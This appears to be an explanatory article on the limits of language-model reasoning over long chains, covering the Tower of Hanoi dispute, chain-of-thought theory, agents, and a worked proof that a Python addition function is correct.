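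Some correct answers were based on bad reasoning. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 statements at depth 22, but it identified the missing fact in its reasoning summary in only 34 of these cases. Many models also answered "unprovable" more often as the problems got deeper. That answer is correct half the time, whether or not the model has followed the chain.

These results don't establish a limit for language models in general. Al-Negheimish and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, and they acknowledge that their output cap (64,000 tokens for most models) may have lowered scores on deep problems.

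### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) had reasoning models write out every move for this and three other puzzles. Accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain puzzle size, and they concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi starts to fall sharply at about eight disks.

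*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the failures might come from having to list every move. It reported that several models, when asked instead for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The comment is a weak source, though it spread widely. The Decoder reports that Alex Lawsen had Claude 4 Opus write it, later explained that it was a joke, and that it contained many mistakes.

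Its objection is still partly right. Solving the puzzle with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, so an output limit of 64,000 tokens leaves fewer than two tokens per move. But eight disks take only 255 moves, which fit easily. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the models wrote less reasoning near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of room left.

Sinha and colleagues explain the early failures more convincingly. They argue that the models fail in carrying out the plan rather than in planning, since they follow the correct plan for many moves before making a mistake. To get 255 moves right half of the time, a model needs an accuracy of 99.73% per move. The same success rate with 15 disks allows only about one error in 47,000 moves. Whether such errors count as failures of reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined, but they refute any claim that these models can write out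 the solution for every number of disks.

### What written-out reasoning changes

Writing out intermediate steps before answering makes a large difference to a transformer, because each new token gets its own pass through the layers and can use the results of earlier steps. Without written-out reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add up more than six numbers in Sinha and colleagues' task.

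Each step may be short, but the chain grows with the problem. The model has to continue chains longer than those it was trained on, and find the right earlier result in more and more text. Chains also use up the context window. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models use 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation, so a window of a million tokens has room for 33 to 200 such calculations.

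Kraus and colleagues identify two operations that transformers have trouble extending to longer chains: copying arbitrary strings and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. Both are needed to simulate a Turing machine, which computes by reading and rewriting the cells of a tape. They also prove that if the alphabet can grow with the problem, the guarantee for written-out reasoning extends from shallow circuits to everything a Turing machine can compute.

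Their construction gives every cell of the tape its own signpost token, so the model can refer to a cell without copying its surroundings. The chain records changes instead of values. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the chain records "0 to 1", "1 to 0" and "0 to 1". There are two changes to 1 and one change to 0, so the cell must now contain 1. The model can work this out by counting, and transformers can extend counting to longer inputs much more easily than they can extend searching for the most recent entry. The chain's length is at most proportional to the input length plus the number of steps the machine takes.

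Like the earlier theorem about C-RASP programs, this guarantee assumes an idealised learner. It also requires an unlimited supply of signposts, although a real model with a window of N tokens would need only N/2 of them. Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million weights on problems of up to length 30 and tested them up to length 60. When the format recorded changes, the networks solved parity at twice the training length, where the usual format failed. For tracking five objects, signposts extended good performance to about 1.7 times the training length, and combining them with recorded changes helped further. These results come from the best three random seeds for each format, so a typical run may do worse.

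The same ideas helped models that others had already trained. Three open models with 7 to 70 billion weights generally did better on problems of length up to 30 when the examples in the prompt used numbers as markers.

Another option is to break the chain into separate steps. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) compares a single written chain with an agent, a loop in which the model repeatedly chooses a small operation and a simple tool carries it out. On arithmetic expressions with 30 operators, the agent scored 18 to 35 percentage points higher than the single chain for the three models tested. On short expressions it sometimes did worse, because each extra decision adds a chance of error.

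### Letting the model write a program

A program stays the same length however long its input is. A model can write one in a few hundred tokens, and a person or a proof checker can then try to prove it correct for every input. The proof does not depend on whether the model worked the program out or remembered it from a textbook.

For addition, a model might write this Python function, which takes two lists of decimal digits with the lowest digit first:

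```python
def add(a, b):
    out, carry = [], 0
    for x, y in zip(a, b):
        s = x + y + carry
        out.append(s % 10)
        carry = s // 10
    return out + [carry]
```

Here `s % 10` is the last digit of s, and `s // 10` is s divided by 10 and rounded down. For 478 + 356, the function runs as follows:

| Columns done | s | Digit written | New carry | Digits so far, plus carry | Sum of the parts read |
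|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 + 6 + 0 = 14 | 4 | 1 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| 2 | 7 + 5 + 1 = 13 | 3 | 1 | 34 + 100 = 134 | 78 + 56 = 134 |
| 3 | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | 8 | 0 | 834 + 0 = 834 | 478 + 356 = 834 |

The last two columns suggest the invariant. After k columns, the number written so far plus carry × 10ᵏ equals the sum of the parts of a and b read so far, and the carry is 0 or 1. This is true at the start, when everything is 0. Reading the next digits, x and y, adds (x + y) × 10ᵏ to the sum of the parts read. The other side grows by the same amount, because the function replaces carry × 10ᵏ with s × 10ᵏ, where s = x + y + carry. The function splits s into a digit and a new carry, which is again 0 or 1 because s is at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. The invariant therefore holds after every column, and the final carry supplies the leading digit, so the function is correct for two numbers of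 any equal length.

The function needs two numbers of equal length because Python's `zip` stops at the end of the shorter list. For 478 + 6, it returns 14. Bie and colleagues tested only pairs of equal length, so this function would pass all their tests. Anyone who tried to prove it correct for all pairs of numbers would find the fault at the loop. Padding the shorter number with leading zeros fixes it.

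The proof also assumes that the computer has enough memory and that Python does what its definition requires. Since 2022, Python has by default raised an error when converting text of more than 4,300 digits into a whole number, so even a one-line script that uses Python's built-in addition fails on longer inputs unless someone changes the setting.

A proof about the program doesn't cover whether the model runs it or copies its input and output correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better in Bie and colleagues' test when it could run code, but it still made errors when it skipped the tool or miscopied the result. The chance of a copying error also grows with length. To add two 1,000-digit numbers, a model has to copy about 3,000 digits into and out of the program. With one error per 10,000 digits, it would get about a quarter of these sums wrong.

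Ordinary code can remove this risk by passing the user's numbers directly to the program and returning its output unchanged. The claim of correctness at every length then concerns the program and that code, since the network only wrote the program. If the model instead writes a new program for every question, each program needs its own proof, and testing the model on a sample of questions is the only way to measure how often it writes a correct one.
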